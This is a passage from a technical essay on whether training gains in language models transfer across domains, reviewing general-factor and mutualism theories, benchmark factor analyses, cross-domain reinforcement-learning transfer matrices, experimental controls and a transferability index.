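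van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, review the objections to this model. Some very narrow tests depend strongly on *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are obviously related tasks, but scores on them often correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also impair one specific ability and leave the rest intact. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these findings are robust, and they regard some overlap between tests as inevitable.

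They favour a different explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. They describe the growth of ability *i* with an equation borrowed from ecology:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

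Here *x* is the level of an ability, *a* its growth rate and *K* the level it would reach alone. *M*ᵢⱼ is the amount of help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus contributions from the others. The final levels correlate even if the limits are unrelated. When every *M* is equal, the pattern of correlations is exactly the one that a single factor with equal loadings would produce. With ten abilities whose limits vary equally, an *M* of only about 0.09 gives correlations of about 0.75.

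Researchers can compare these theories by following people over time, because mutualism predicts who will improve. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* analysed data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in abstract reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model explained the changes better than a model based on *g*. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulations showed that a data set of this size would almost certainly have favoured a rival theory if that theory had been true.

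The four explanations can produce the same correlations and still imply very different amounts of transfer. Suppose that training raises one of ten skills by 10 units, and that every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.75 across models:

| Why the skills correlate | Average rise in each other skill |
|---|---|
| One ability behind all ten | 10 |
| Overlapping basic processes | 7.5 |
| Skills that help each other grow | about 3 |
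| Developer effort on each skill separately | 0 |

The figures rest on a different assumption in each row: training acts on the common ability in the first, improves all of the skill's processes equally in the second, and leaves the skills time to settle at their new levels in the third. Real training might not meet any of these assumptions. But researchers can't determine the transfer from the correlation alone, so they need experiments that train models in one domain and test them in others.

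Van der Maas and colleagues use thermometers and economic indexes to illustrate the difference between measuring a common cause and only summarizing data. A factor fitted to readings from many poor thermometers measures temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index summarizes many numbers, but a rise in the index doesn't cause individual companies to do better.

### What the factor tracks across models

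Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for the factor's source in more mundane differences between models, such as release date. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and for 77% after Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time from every benchmark. All the correlations stayed positive, so the trend over time strengthens the factor but is not its only source.

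Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as developers specialize. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released over the following six months. With so few models, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The period since September 2024 included only four models, too few for a significance test. In the periods Krakauer could test, no second factor was larger than random data would produce.

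Differences in model size, measured by the number of adjustable weights (parameters), could also produce a strong general factor. Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), analyses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 short reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. In a standard factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Kearns concluded that this factor mostly reflected size, because it split into factors of 41%, 36% and 14% in a new statistical model that included size.

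But the new model also converted scores to log-odds, to allow for the S-shaped relation between ability and score. When Kearns made only this conversion and left size out, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore comes more from the shape of the curve than from size. The remaining correlation of 0.48 also shows that, even among models of similar size, those that do well on one task tend to do well on many others.

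Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used the same leaderboard but reached a different conclusion about the factor. They compared six structures using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and preferred the one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They called the general factor "real and stable". It rose steadily with model size, even after they allowed for who had submitted each model and how its developers had tuned it.

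The study's criticism concerns benchmark scores. Some pairs of questions remained correlated in ways that none of the six structures could explain, and grouping questions by benchmark explained only part of the remaining correlation. When models were ranked by the general factor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%. A high leaderboard position is therefore weak evidence of an exceptionally high score on the general factor.

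Both studies link the factor to model size, but that link is compatible with either of Epoch AI's worlds. A larger model might have more of a single general ability, or it might have room for more separate skills.

A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one and includes groups of people alongside the models. The fitted abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The extension predicts left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. This is partly because people find many abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both. The evidence for these particular four abilities is weaker. Only 6% of the score table is filled, and separate runs of the fitting procedure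 gave different abilities until it included the assumptions that experts do at least as well as less skilled people and that new versions of a model tend to improve.

Factor analysis can also miss a general ability. The ADeLe Team, which develops a method for rating the abilities that each test question requires, points out that an ability won't appear as a factor if nearly all models have it or nearly all lack it. For example, nearly every benchmark requires reading ordinary English, but every current model can do this, so the ability explains almost none of the differences in scores. A factor therefore describes how a particular set of models differ, and adding new models can change it.

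### Differences between models and changes within one

Even if one ability explained the differences between models, a training run might change something else. Models differ in size, pre-training data and developer, but post-training a model changes none of these. If size accounts for much of the general factor, post-training can't raise scores in the same way.

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested the corresponding assumption in people. Over six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 practised nine tasks on about 100 days. The tasks covered speed of comparison, memory for lists and pairs, and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). The researchers could calculate two kinds of correlation between tasks. One shows whether people who are better than others at one task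 are also better at another. The other shows whether a given person does better at both tasks on the same days.

The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and its place in the pattern varied from person to person. One reason is that some causes affect only differences between people or only changes within a person. Genes differ between people but don't change from one day to the next, while someone's motivation can vary from day to day even if it is average overall.

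The study shows that a factor can be strong across individuals and weak within each of them. It measured daily variation in people who were practising, so we can't use it to predict what post-training does to a language model. The closest equivalent for models is to test one model repeatedly during training and see which scores change together.

### When scores rise without the factor

A set of scores can rise even if the ability behind the general factor stays the same. Psychologists face this problem when they interpret the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over time. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* puts the rise at roughly two to four points per decade since the early twentieth century. People may have become more intelligent, or more familiar with particular kinds of puzzle.

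To tell these apart, researchers check for measurement invariance. A test has this property across two groups if people with the same ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. In the factor model, this means adding a baseline *τ* for each test:

$$z_{mb} = \tau_b + \lambda_b f_m + u_{mb}$$

The other symbols mean the same as in the original factor model. Full invariance requires every test to have the same baseline and loading in both groups. If it holds, a rise in the factor raises each test score in proportion to that test's loading. A test whose score rises much more than its loading predicts has become easier for some other reason.

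The Flynn effect often fails this check. *To g or Not to g?* compared the scores of 1,187 children on three versions of a standard intelligence test, using data from 1957 to 1999. Non-verbal subtest scores rose more than their loadings on *g* predicted, and verbal subtest scores rose less. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* notes that IQ tests are often not invariant over time. But *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a reversal of the Flynn effect that passed the check.

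Researchers could run the same check on language models before and after training. A single model gives only one set of benchmark scores before and one after, which is too few to estimate loadings. They could instead give, say, 200 different base models the same post-training and follow these steps:

1. Fit the same factor structure to the scores before and after, letting loadings and baselines differ.
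2. Require each benchmark's loading to be the same before and after, and see whether the fit becomes clearly worse.
3. Require each benchmark's baseline to be the same as well, and check the fit again.
4. If the fit holds up, estimate how much the factor rose.

The before and after scores come from the same models, so the analysis would have to account for the correlation between them. It should also avoid treating near-copies of one base model as independent cases.

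For a single model, researchers can use loadings estimated from other models. Under the loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found, if post-training raised the factor by one standard deviation, scores should rise by about 0.94 standard deviations on GPQA Diamond and 0.77 on Humanity's Last Exam, each measured in that benchmark's own standard deviations. If scores instead rose by 0.2 on GPQA Diamond and 1.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, that would suggest a cause specific to Humanity's Last Exam, such as training on similar questions. This method assumes that differences between models predict changes within one model.

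The leaderboard data contain such a pattern. Hardy and colleagues compared models with and without a chat template, a standard format for conversations that usually goes with instruction tuning. Models with a template were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, but 0.22 units lower on the general factor and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to a test of reasoning about long stories and puzzles. Someone who looked only at the IFEval scores might think instruction tuning had made the models more capable in general. The comparison is between different models, so it can't prove that the tuning caused these differences.

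Passing the invariance check would not prove a general gain either. A developer who trained separately for every benchmark could raise each score by exactly the amount predicted by that benchmark's loading on the general factor. The check is more informative if it includes benchmarks unlike anything in the training data, because separate training can't explain a rise in those scores.

### What the factor's predictions support

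A defender of the general factor can reply that it predicts scores not used to fit it, which a meaningless average should not do. Kearns estimated models' abilities from 18 tasks and used them to predict scores on the nineteenth, fitting the relation on the weaker 80% of scores and testing it on the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using model size alone, 1.47 using principal components, and 1.16 using the new model's factors. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both predicted far better than size alone.

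Ho and colleagues found that the factor also predicts the time horizon, a measure with a more concrete meaning. Epoch AI likewise reports that its index correlated highly with the logarithm of the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR, until METR's measure reached its ceiling. A score fitted to exam questions and puzzles therefore provides information about how well models handle long tasks.

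These results make the factor a useful summary for comparing models and for guessing how a new one will do on a familiar kind of test, but they do not show that one ability causes the scores. In the example of ten causally unrelated skills, the average of any nine has a correlation of 0.85 with the tenth and explains 72% of its variance. The prediction works because the same developers put effort into all ten, and it would fail for a model whose developer left out the tenth skill.

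Statistical models that assume several abilities can also predict well. Hardy and colleagues found that six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, predicted held-out answers about as accurately as their preferred structure with a general factor, but explained the correlations between benchmarks less well. The ADeLe Team's method uses 18 predefined abilities to predict whether a language model will answer a given question correctly. On types of task that were new to the method, it gave a correctly answered question a higher chance of success than a wrongly answered one in about 73% to 85% of pairs, depending on the language model.

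A prediction about a task that no developer had prepared for would be stronger evidence for a deep world. Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which could make the factor look weaker than it is.

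Early results of this kind lend some support to the deep view. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and considers an unlikely target for post-training. They are also nearly as good at rebuilding large software packages in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure how far this extends to tasks less like the training data, especially those where a program can't easily check the answer.

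## Training in one domain and testing in the others

A correlation of 0.75 between two skills can occur whether gains in one transfer completely to the other or not at all. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a training experiment, in which they choose what the model trains on and then measure which other scores change.

### The transfer matrix

Transfer is a causal effect, so measuring it requires the score that the model would have had without the training. Psychologists can't observe the same person both with and without training, so they compare groups of people. Researchers who study language models can copy the model, train the copy and keep the original. For source domain *s* and target domain *t*, transfer is

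$$T_{s\to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[S_t(M_s)\big] - S_t(M_0)$$

where *M*₀ is the base model, *M*ₛ is a copy trained in domain *s*, and *S*ₜ is the score in domain *t*. The average 𝔼 covers repeated training runs, which differ by chance in the order of the examples and in the answers the model happens to try.

To build a transfer matrix, researchers train several copies of one base model, each in a different domain, with the same recipe and ideally the same number of examples. They then test every copy in every domain. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, built such a matrix for a 7-billion-parameter model in the Qwen2.5 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model acted as an agent in five simulated environments: an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items from the game Minecraft (TextCraft), household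 tasks (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). Each row of the table gives the changes in score, in points, after reinforcement learning in one environment:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
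| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The cells on the diagonal, where the model was trained and tested in the same environment, average about 41 points. The other twenty cells measure transfer and average 3.4 points, but they vary widely. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, and Xi and colleagues observed that the model had learned to write better search queries, which also help in WebShop. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and the researchers think the model came to depend on the list.

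The pattern is different in the last column, where training in any of the other four environments raised the BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points. Since such different kinds of training had similar effects, the cause may be something they share, such as practice at giving commands in a format the environment accepts.

### Controls

Some differences between cells are due to chance. Training runs with different random seeds produce different models, and small tests add error. The programming benchmark HumanEval has 164 problems, so a model that can solve 80% of such problems will typically score about 3 percentage points above or below that. A single year's AIME mathematics exam has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran each experiment with three seeds in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta study of agents.

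Researchers also have to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, to test. If they pick the one that scores best on the target tests, they can mistake noise for transfer. Suppose training has no effect on some target, and the scores of 20 checkpoints scatter independently around the base model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the 20 will be about 1.9 points above the base model on average. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the last four checkpoints of every run. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a formal guarantee for scores in a new domain. Its margin of error depends only on the size of the test, provided that nobody used the test to choose the model.

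The choice of checkpoint can change the sign of the result. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions from the web and tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The base model scored 43.4. The trained model scored 53.5 after five passes through the data, a gain of 10.1 points, and 38.9 after fifteen, a loss of 4.5.

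Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal amounts of training. In a common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers each problem several times, and training favours the better answers. If every answer passes or every answer fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that a base model from Meta's Llama family produced no correct answers in several domains, so they had to start from a version that already followed instructions.

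The control that researchers most often leave out is a copy trained for just as long on unrelated material, *M*ᵤ. Its score allows a second comparison:

$$C_{s\to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[S_t(M_s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S_t(M_u)\big]$$

*T* measures how much the model improved in the target domain, and *C* measures how much of that improvement depended on the content of the source domain. The two can differ greatly when training starts from a base model, which may solve a problem correctly but get no credit because it wrote the answer in the wrong form. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter base model often wrote programs containing the escape code for a line break instead of an actual line break. Converting these codes to real line breaks raised its score on the programming benchmark MBPP from 9.8 to 43.1 without any training.

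### Six reasoning domains in GURU

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) published an early full matrix for reasoning tasks. They assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems with automatic checks in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) and questions about the contents of tables. They drew 3,000 problems at random from each domain and used them to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each run continued until its scores levelled off.

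Mathematics, code and science scores rose after training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tabular scores mostly rose only after training in their own. The pattern was similar at both model sizes, although the 32-billion-parameter model also improved modestly on tabular tasks after training in other domains. Within domains, transfer also depended on difficulty. Training in other domains readily raised scores on easier tests such as HumanEval and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. It raised scores much less on the harder AIME24 and LiveCodeBench, and hardly at all on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

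Cheng and colleagues chose each model's checkpoint by its average score on all 13 test tasks, including those in the target domains, so their transfer figures are probably a little too high. But this choice affected every row of the matrix, so it is unlikely to explain why only some domains gained.

A model trained on all 18,000 problems together did about as well in each domain as the model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. The six kinds of training therefore didn't noticeably interfere with each other.

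A further experiment changed the source domain from the inside. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, and trained another copy on mainly hard ones:

| Test | Mixed mathematics | Hard mathematics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
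| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

After training on the hard problems, the model scored higher on competition mathematics and lower on easy programming, but the evidence is not strong. The AIME24 gain is fewer than two problems out of 30, and the HumanEval loss of 15 problems is about twice the standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. Still, HumanEval accuracy collapsed partway through training, which looks more like a real change than a chance result on one test. If the effect is real, transfer from mathematics to code depends on which mathematics problems the model trains on, so no single number can describe it.

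#### Pretraining exposure as an explanation

Cheng and colleagues suggest that performance in mathematics, code and science improves with training in other domains because pre-training included so much material from these three. Reinforcement learning in any domain can then bring out skills the model already has. Pre-training included few logic puzzles or program simulations, so the model has to learn these skills from examples. The researchers add that GURU training increased the chance of solving a logic puzzle at least once in many attempts, which fits this account.

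But they offer exposure as a hypothesis and didn't measure how much of each domain the pre-training data contained. The unfamiliar domains in their matrix also include some of the hardest tests, and difficulty alone reduces transfer even within mathematics. Answer format is another possible explanation. The logic and simulation tasks require answers in special tags or a structured block of data, whereas mathematics answers go in a box. But tabular answers go in the same kind of box, so format can't be the whole explanation.

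Yang and colleagues' results seem to contradict the GURU matrix. They took most of their training data from GURU, used 1,000 problems per domain and trained models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. In their matrix, training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, and training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Differences in the tests may explain much of the disagreement. The GURU matrix used only the CodeI/O benchmark for simulation, while Yang and colleagues also used the two halves of CRUXEval. When they trained their smaller model on all six domains, its CodeI/O score rose by only 2 points, while its CRUXEval scores rose by about 20. With CodeI/O alone, their matrix would also have shown little transfer to simulation.

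The same study found that mathematics was among the weakest source domains. Yang and colleagues also attribute this to pre-training, arguing that Qwen base models have already seen so much mathematics and code that more practice improves those skills but does little for others. Heavy exposure to a domain could therefore make it easy to improve by training on other domains, but a poor source of improvement for them. To test either explanation directly, researchers would have to pre-train otherwise identical models on different amounts of data from one domain, such as logic puzzles, and then build a matrix for each model.

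### When unrelated training produces the same gain

Training experiments in different domains usually differ in both their prompts and how the answers are scored. Yin and colleagues separated the two. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same learning algorithm and settings, each on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects, or ordinary chat requests. For mathematics and web questions, the reward could come from a verifier that checks the final answer. For any prompt, it could instead come from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to rate whole responses and is never given a correct answer.

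AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation. Another language model compares each response with a reference model's response, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
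| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training with a verifier raised HumanEval scores by 24.4 points, although the training set contained almost no programming. Chat training raised them by 23.8 points. With chat as the unrelated control, *C* is only 0.6 points, so almost none of the gain was transfer from mathematics to code.

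Chat training also nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500, scoring 79.2 against 79.8. Mathematics training had a clearer advantage on AIME, raising the score from 7.7 to 14.3, compared with 11.7 for chat training. Chat is an imperfect control because 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics and 24% concerned technology and computing. Those prompts may have helped, but they can't explain why mathematics training improved programming just as much.

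Scores didn't improve on every test. GPQA stayed at 43.4 after mathematics training with a verifier, and rose to 49.0 after training on the same prompts with a reward model. Neither result is strong evidence about scientific reasoning, because two runs of another configuration that differed only in their seed scored 4.0 points apart on GPQA.

Conversation scores depended on both prompts and reward. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with mathematics prompts, compared with 12.7 with web questions. With the reward model, scores rose as the prompts became more open-ended. A mathematics problem gives the reward model little to judge besides the solution, while responses to a request for travel advice can be better or worse in many ways. Chat training therefore produced nearly all the gains of mathematics training, along with further gains that mathematics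 training did not produce.

A gain that appears whatever the model trains on counts as a general gain. Its cause may be much less interesting than a new reasoning ability, however, and several of Yin and colleagues' other results suggest that the model largely learned to give complete answers in a usable form:

- After one pass through the mathematics data, the model's HumanEval score had fallen to 7.3. It reached 81.1 by the fifth pass. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.
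- The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at only 32.9 on HumanEval, well below the 4-billion-parameter model's 58.5. After mathematics training, it scored 87.2. The larger model was probably not the worse programmer to begin with, so its starting score must have understated what it could do.
- A Llama model that already followed instructions went from 54.9 to 56.7 on HumanEval under the same mathematics training.
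- Just 1,000 chat prompts were enough to bring the 4-billion-parameter model to 83.5.

Format can't explain all of the improvement, because the researchers' analysis of errors led them to attribute most of the MATH500 gain to fewer reasoning errors. Copies of the model trained to imitate 5,000 example solutions or conversations reached only 62.2 and 64.6 on HumanEval, and both got worse at MATH500. Something about reinforcement learning on the model's own answers therefore seems to have mattered, beyond the further training itself.

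The 24-point rise on HumanEval shows why a capability gain in an untrained domain may be a poor analogue of a sharp left turn. If the base model could already write most of these programs, the gain doesn't test its alignment on much that is new, even though it would seem to satisfy the DeepMind researchers' Claim 1, that capabilities generalize far.

### Asymmetric and negative transfer

Transfer from one domain to another poorly predicts transfer in the opposite direction. In Xi and colleagues' matrix, SearchQA training raised WebShop by 18.5 points, but WebShop training raised SearchQA by only 2.1. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in models trained to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics answers improved selection of code, but training on code did little to improve selection of mathematics answers. *From Passive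 Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found strong asymmetries in transfer between six social and negotiation environments, and used them to choose the order in which to train a 4-billion-parameter model on those environments.

Thorndike's theory of identical elements suggests one reason why transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose that task A needs two skills, and task B needs those two and two more. Training on B practises everything A requires, while training on A covers only half of B. Transfer towards a target that starts near its maximum score will also look small, because the score has little room to improve. Training on a source with unreliable rewards teaches the model less. For example, according to the answer-selection study, a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, whereas a checker for mathematics rarely accepts a wrong answer.

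Training can also do harm within what most people would call a single domain. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train a 4-billion-parameter model to disprove mathematical statements, all of which were false. When the model was then given true theorems in the same style of prompt, the share it recognized as true fell from 27% to 0% with all four seeds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only valid counterexamples raised the share to 65%. When asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the imitation-trained model still recognized 21% as true, compared with 36% before training, so the collapse was partly specific to one kind of prompt.

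Such losses can be widespread in agent training. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. In their main comparison, scores rose by 20 to 61 points in the environment used for training. They fell by 1.9 to 8.0 points in all twelve pairings of a training environment with a different test environment. ALFWorld training lowered WebShop scores by 7.8 points, whereas in Xi and colleagues' matrix it raised them by 5.7.

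The different starting points may explain part of this. The Llama model initially failed nearly every task in WebShop and SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first gave it some practice in WebShop and then examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Later training may have weakened these recently learned skills. But the model had no such preparation in Sokoban, and its Sokoban scores fell too.

Realism didn't predict which training did the least harm. Training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved other abilities better than training on the household tasks of ALFWorld, even after longer training had made Sokoban's in-domain gain the larger of the two. Liu and colleagues suspected that transfer improves when an environment requires long plans and gives the agent a lot of information to sort through. Four environments are too few to establish this by comparison, so they tested the second factor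 directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training episodes. For the model trained in WebShop, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0 to 25.8, which turned a loss of 4.9 points into a gain of 3.9. The task and its rewards hadn't changed, so whether training helps or harms performance in another domain can depend on features of the training that are unrelated to its subject.

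### From small models to frontier models

Full matrices are rare for the largest models, because each row requires a separate training run. Developers and data companies more often publish a single row. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, for example from 67.4 to 82.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 5.0 to 25.0 on SWE-Marathon. Scores rose even on tests released after the researchers had collected their training data, so leaked questions are an unlikely cause. But all six benchmarks test coding agents, which makes this near transfer, and the researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data.

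Reports disagree on how widely gains from coding training transfer. Xiaomi states in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that large-scale training on coding tasks also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reinforcement learning limited to code and search did not improve scores on a set of other agent benchmarks, while training on a broad collection of synthetic agent tasks improved them substantially. The two developers used different models and tests, so both results may be correct. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which general training in using software tools raised scores on two other tool-use benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while scores in mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose modestly.

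Frontier developers train their models in many domains at once, so the most relevant test for them is to leave one domain out. *LatentGym* (2026) used this design, which is close to the thought experiment of repeating a release without its programming data. Models trained in all environments except one always did better than the base model in the missing environment, where their total reward was 14% higher on average. Broad training may therefore transfer even where training in most single domains transfers little, though these environments were deliberately built to share a structure that real domains may lack.

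The size of the gains in small base models is a poor guide to what to expect in frontier models. Much of the 24-point rise on HumanEval seems to come from turning a text predictor into a model that answers questions properly, which happens in frontier models long before their later reinforcement learning begins. The Llama model that gained only 1.8 points is probably the closer comparison in this respect, despite its size. Broader pre-training, however, could increase transfer in frontier models. If exposure to a domain in pre-training makes it easier to improve through training in other domains, models with broader pre-training should have more domains that behave like mathematics and fewer that behave like logic puzzles. The modest tabular gains in the 32-billion-parameter GURU model fit this prediction, but two sizes of one model family are not enough to establish a trend.

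## Turning gains into a transfer score

A transfer matrix has a separate number for every pair of domains, which is too much detail for comparing dozens of models. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a single score for models trained on mathematics, the Transferability Index. For a group *g* of *n* target benchmarks, it is

$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\% \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{S_b(M_s) - S_b(M_0)}{S_b(M_0)}$$

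where *S* is the score on benchmark *b*, *M*₀ is the model before training and *M*ₛ is the trained copy. Each gain counts relative to the starting score, so a rise from 20% to 30% is a relative gain of 50%. If mathematics scores rise by 50% on average in this sense and target scores rise by 10%, the index is 20%. A negative index means that the target scores fell while mathematics improved.

### Mathematics training with SFT and reinforcement learning

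Huan and colleagues first calculated the index for more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Their main comparison covers nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and five trained with reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, all nine SFT models had a negative index, and four of the five reinforcement-learning models had a positive one. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the two groups' indices overlapped.

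The audit can't show that the training method caused the difference, because the starting models differed too. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models that already followed instructions, while all five reinforcement-learning models started from base models. On the instruction-following test IFEval, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7 after SFT, and SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4 to 48.4 after reinforcement learning. Their final scores were similar, but OpenThinker2-7B had more room to fall because it started much higher.

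Huan and colleagues removed this problem with a controlled study. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, one with the long working-out that the larger model writes in its "thinking" mode and one without it. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

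| Benchmark | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| AIME24 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME25 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| *Other reasoning* | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
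| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| *Non-reasoning* | | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised all twelve scores, and both kinds of SFT lowered all four non-reasoning scores. The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* now attributes transfer more specifically to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning.

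### Recalculating the index

The scores in the table are enough to recalculate the index for other reasoning tasks:

| | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
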